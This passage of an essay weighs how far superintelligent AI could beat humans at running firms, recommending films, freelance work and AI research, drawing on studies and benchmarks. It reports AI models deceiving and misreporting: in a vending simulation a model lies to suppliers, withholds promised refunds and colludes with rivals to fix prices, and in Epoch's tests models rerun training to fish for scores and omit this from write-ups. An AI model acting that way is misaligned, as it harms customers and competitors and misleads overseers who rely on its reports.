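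1. Engineers can test a bridge design or a program before anyone relies on it, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until a company has followed it.
2. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less a better mind can foresee, because the world is chaotic and other people react.
3. Superior intelligence therefore gains much more in engineering than in strategy.
4. People can use AI engineers too.
5. An AI chief executive would therefore have little advantage over a human one with AI help.

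Barak and Edelman add that a board can understand an adviser's suggestion to sell a product at a loss to win market share. An AI chief executive might instead propose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only after examining an enormous number of possible replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly. They doubt that such plans would often work in business, where unexpected events soon upset them.

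They also think long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error, because a plan with many steps usually hits a dead end before the learner can find out anything about what leads to success. But human executives have the same problem, and few of them get to try more than a handful of strategies in a career.

The argument works better if it is about how easily work can be checked instead of how long it takes. One reader fairly objected that scientists also pursue long-term plans, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed it. But mathematicians can check each step of a proof, however long the project takes, while even years of profits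 or losses may not show whether a company's strategy is good.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that superior intelligence brings a superior ability to manipulate, and they mention how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. The analogy is imperfect, since the debating experiments confirm that arguments can persuade adults, but the AI's tie at human speed gives their doubt some support.

### What Swedish test scores show

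Barak and Edelman take their main evidence about leadership from research by Dal Bó and colleagues on who enters politics. That research uses scores from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
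| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests, at about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

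However, an occupation's average score depends on how people get into it. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, which measure much the same thing as the army's test. Boards choosing a chief executive also want experience, energy and an ability to win people's trust, and some firms pass to the founder's son.

If boards choose the most suitable one person in a thousand, the people they choose will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with suitability, the average test score of these people will be 3.4*r* standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish figure of 0.85 then implies that *r* is 0.25, which would make intelligence a fairly small part of what boards look for. If boards are less selective, *r* must be higher.

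This partly supports Barak and Edelman, but it doesn't mean that extra intelligence would be useless to a chief executive. Only about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence. If a board also wanted someone in the top 1% for energy and the top 1% for winning trust, and these qualities were unrelated, only one person in 7.4 million would qualify, or about one in all of Sweden. Boards have to compromise because so few people have all the qualities they want. A machine's designers would not face this shortage, although they would still have to give the machine the other qualities.

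Average scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. One explanation is that intelligence is worth more when a decision affects more people and money. Another is that large firms can be choosier.

Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer leaders, since firms that pay their leaders so much would presumably have hired cleverer ones already. But they also say that people often disagree about whether a chief executive has done well. If so, boards could easily fail to notice that cleverer chief executives do better.

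### Compounding, speed and copies

A small advantage in strategy can become a large one over time. If two companies start at the same size and grow by 5% and 7% a year, the second will be 21% larger than the first after ten years and 76% larger after thirty. But the advantage has to last, and rivals can copy a strategy once they see it working.

An AI leader would also gain from speed. A person who spends half an hour on each decision can make about 20 in a ten-hour day. If the firm's AI engineers raise 2,000 questions a day, their human boss can consider 1% of them. The engineers must wait or decide the rest themselves. As the boss delegates more, the firm becomes more like one with an AI chief executive.

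Asking a person to approve an AI's advice may also make the result worse. *Choose Your Agent* compares AI as an adviser, a coach and a delegate that bargains on a person's behalf, and reports an advantage for the delegate. This is evidence against the human-led firm, but it comes from a game with nine turns and a clear score, where Barak and Edelman would expect a machine to do well.

Copies of an AI leader could talk to every customer and supplier at once and pool what they learned. They could also run a thousand shops, each in a different way, and compare the results more thoroughly than human managers ever could. But a five-year strategy would still take five years to test. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that learning more about people and organisations often requires experimenting on them, and that societies will not and should not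 let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. They add that much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

### Machines in charge of a shop

The best-known tests of AI managers involve very small businesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it was weak at dealing with people. Employees quickly learned what it would agree to and talked it into discounts. The shop lost money, partly because of these discounts and because Claude sold metal cubes below cost.

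Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models had made the shop mostly profitable. It had also added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite the chief executive. Better record-keeping and stricter procedures seemed to help more.

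Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000. The previous record, set three months earlier, was about $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the model had much room to improve even in this simple business. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but neither test compared a machine with a person who had AI assistants, which is the comparison that matters for Barak and Edelman's argument.

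Opus 4.6 made some of its profit dishonestly. It promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it also persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Simulated customers can't sue or warn their friends, so a real business would probably gain less from such tactics, and less still the longer it dealt with the same people.

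## Everyday choices and paid work

Terence Tao is one of the best mathematicians alive, but Noah Smith thinks Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch. Smith suspects that machines will similarly overtake Tao in mathematics but may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a restaurant or a film, because doing much better may not be mathematically possible.

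A machine might do no better than a person for any of three reasons:

1. The task is at its ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful adult.
2. The information that would settle the answer is in someone's head. Tao can't deduce that his guest is tired of noodles.
3. The machine isn't good enough yet. If a person does better with the same information, a better machine could too.

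Missing information limits every superintelligence, but only until the machine asks or watches. Suppose a guest chooses the noodle bar on half of all days, the curry house on a quarter, and the pizzeria and the café on an eighth each. A stranger needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where the guest wants to eat today. A friend who knows these habits can ask about the noodle bar first and the curry house second, and needs 1.75 questions on average. Even a superintelligence could not average fewer without learning more about the guest.

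Tao's ordinary advice on lunch is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how good such advice can be, since he knows no more than anyone else about the guest or the restaurants. A machine could know every menu in the city, how long the queues are and what the guest has ordered for the past ten years. This could make a large difference in a foreign city with thousands of restaurants, but even perfect advice would make lunch only slightly better near the office, where the guest already knows five decent places.

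Some users already see little gain from stronger models in everyday life. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that "for a thousand household uses" Anthropic's strongest public model is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, the next model down. Answers to household questions may already be nearly as good as they can be, or both models may lack the same facts about the household.

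### What film ratings show about taste

Asking people what they like works only if they know, which can be tested by having them rate the same films more than once. In 1995, Will Hill and colleagues had people rate films twice, six weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of ratings. Dan Cosley and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who rated a film again gave it the same score only about 60% of the time. In 2009, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues asked 118 people to rate 100 films on three occasions. A person's ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five, depending on how they measured the difference.

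These differences set a floor on the error of any recommender. Suppose that each rating is the person's lasting opinion plus a random slip with variance σ². The difference between two ratings contains two slips, so its variance is 2σ², and

typical slip = typical difference ÷ √2.

That comes to between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. A recommender with complete data on everyone's lasting opinion of every film would still mispredict their next rating by this much, unless it could also detect their mood.

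The best-known attempt to approach this floor was the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error of its recommender by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers. Thousands of teams took part, and one won almost three years later.

| Method | Typical error (stars) |
|---|---|
| Predicting each film's average rating | 1.05 |
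| Netflix's own recommender in 2006 | 0.95 |
| Winning entry in 2009 | 0.86 |
| Floor implied by repeated ratings | 0.39–0.58 |

The gap between the winner's error and the floor set by people's inconsistent ratings is three to five times the winner's improvement over Netflix's own system. The true gap may be smaller, because the volunteers who rated films again could have remembered their earlier scores and so looked more consistent than they are. Even so, random slips in rating explain less than half of the winner's squared error, so film recommendation still had room to improve in 2009.

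Cleverer analysis of the same kind of data has closed little of that distance. In 2019, Steffen Rendle, Li Zhang and Yehuda Koren (a member of the winning team) found that a carefully tuned version of a method from the time of the prize beat every newer method that researchers had reported on a standard collection of ten million film ratings. Most of the remaining error probably comes from facts that ratings don't contain, such as who else was watching or which member of the family was using the account.

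Asking people again seems to help more. Amatriain and colleagues also reported that using repeated ratings to clean up the data improved predictions by as much as 14%. That was a bigger gain than the one that won the prize, though the group of people was far smaller. A superintelligent recommender would gain in the same way, by asking better questions and noticing when somebody stops watching after ten minutes.

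A recommender can also improve its accuracy by changing people's opinions instead of learning them. Cosley and colleagues showed some people false predictions of how they would rate a film, and those people's ratings moved towards the predictions.

### Freelance projects

Clients decide whether the work they pay for is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, video games, product designs and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compared the results and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's.

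In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap projects, and together they made up only 1.2% of the collection's total value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The agents scored low in 2025 because of their own limited ability. Every project was achievable, because a professional had already completed it. The briefs also contained the necessary information, because the freelancers wrote them and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to a client. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some having more than one of these faults. The failures were often crude, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked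 for eight minutes, or a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next.

The later improvement supports this explanation. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, although nobody added anything to the briefs.

The index can't measure how far machines might eventually exceed professionals, because a project counts as a success once the agent's work is as good as the freelancer's. An agent that designed a logo ten times as effective as the freelancer's would get the same credit as one that matched it.

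It also leaves out work where missing information matters most, such as tutoring and project management. A tutor has to find out what the pupil has misunderstood, and the pupil often can't say. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

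In some jobs, something other than thinking limits how much a worker can get done. The online essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives three examples: an assembly line worker can't move faster than the line, a crane operator can't lift faster than the crane, and a customer support agent can't hold a conversation faster than the customer. A genius in any of these jobs would get little more done than a competent person. But the customer limits only the speed of each conversation, and a machine can hold ten thousand conversations at once.

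### A research group's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models could replace its staff. The tasks fell into five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. The first full run, in October 2026, included 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

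The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

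A score of 82% is less useful than it sounds, because somebody still has to find the other 18%. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and checking a machine's draft takes three. If the draft is acceptable with probability *a*, and the employee starts again whenever it isn't, the expected time is

3 + 10(1 − *a*) hours.

The model saves time only if *a* is above 30%. If its drafts were always nearly right but never acceptable, the work would take 13 hours instead of 10. An employee can often repair a draft instead of discarding it, so the loss would be smaller. But the benefit can still arrive suddenly, when a model gets good enough for people to stop checking its work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, for example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch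 now partly automates that step.

Employees do these tasks to the required standard, so the models still had room to improve. They may have fallen short partly because they lacked information. An organisation's taste in charts is partly unwritten, and the models could not ask a colleague when unsure, as a new employee could. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, and it still produced a cluttered graph where a staff designer drew a simple one. A few minutes of comments from the designer might have fixed the model's graph.

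Other failures were clearly caused by the AI itself. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It had all the information it needed to notice its mistake, but presented the result as an important finding about those models. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

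Fable 5.1 reached 65% and, within weeks, Fable 5.2 reached 82%, even though both had to work without help from colleagues. This also suggests that much of the gap is due to weak models.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch asked two models to invent a new way of training language models that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That paper was too new for either model to have seen, and neither had access to the internet. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

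OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made almost no progress. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

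A better method existed, so the models had not reached the limit of what was possible. They also did not need to ask anyone for missing facts, because they could test ideas by experiment. The remaining explanation is a weakness in the models themselves, and a further test helps to locate it. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and seemed to remember details of it. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of the models tested, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, so they had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they did not have to think of it.

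The human baseline here is unusually demanding because Owen and Bye chose a method that had worked well enough to become a paper. Nobody counted the researchers who tried to improve training that year and failed. If one in 20 attempts by good researchers produces a gain that large, a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours would usually have fallen short too. A fairer comparison would give several people the same task and computing time.

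*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* comes closer to separating execution from judgement. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but that was not enough to make much progress on the questions themselves. Good ideas were likewise not enough in Epoch's test.

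### Reliability on easy questions

A machine that can do a task may not do it every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in 136 groups of four, and within each group they differed only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

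The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole group right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences on a single try became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one answer and 29.4 points on 16.

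If mistakes were independent, Astra's 97.8% on a single try would give it a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in 16 tries (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because it nearly always gets the same few questions wrong. Astra is very dependable on everything else, but asking it again won't reveal the errors. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

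People aren't perfectly reliable either. They answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. Four people tried each question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same person repeatedly, so we don't know how a human would score on 16 answers in a row.

The bigger difference is in which questions people and the models got wrong. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. A picture contains all the information needed to count the mugs in it, so these errors come from a weakness in the models rather than from missing information or a limit on how well anyone could do. Longer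 reasoning hardly helps with images. Raising the effort of one Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high improved its 16-answer score by only 3.1 points on visual questions, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic ones.

Machines that can do hard tasks but fail at easy ones are awkward to supervise. A manager who has seen an assistant prove a difficult theorem would not normally check whether it can count. But in the freelance projects, someone had to check for errors that basic, because agents drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch.

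### Fewer diagnostic errors, similar patients

Robert Korom and colleagues measured clinicians' errors and patients' recovery across 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics owned by the company Penda Health (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Some clinicians had a tool, based on an OpenAI model, that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

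The patients did not clearly do better. When the clinics contacted them about a week later, around 4% in each group said they were not feeling better, and the difference was not statistically significant. This finding is more believable because Penda and OpenAI, which ran the study together, would both have liked a better result.

The limited room for improvement explains much of this. Most people who visit such a clinic have illnesses that clear up within days, often regardless of the diagnosis. If 96% recover anyway, a perfect doctor could help at most the other 4% by this measure, and some of them have conditions that no treatment cures in a week.

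Because bad outcomes are so rare, an improvement would also be hard to detect. If the tool cut the share of patients who were still ill from 4% to 3.6%, a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benefit might also come later, since a patient with undiagnosed high blood pressure can feel well for years.

The tool also lacked information, because it received only what the clinician typed. If a patient never mentioned a two-month cough, the model had no basis for suggesting tuberculosis, however much medical knowledge it contained. It could have prompted the clinician to ask about a cough.
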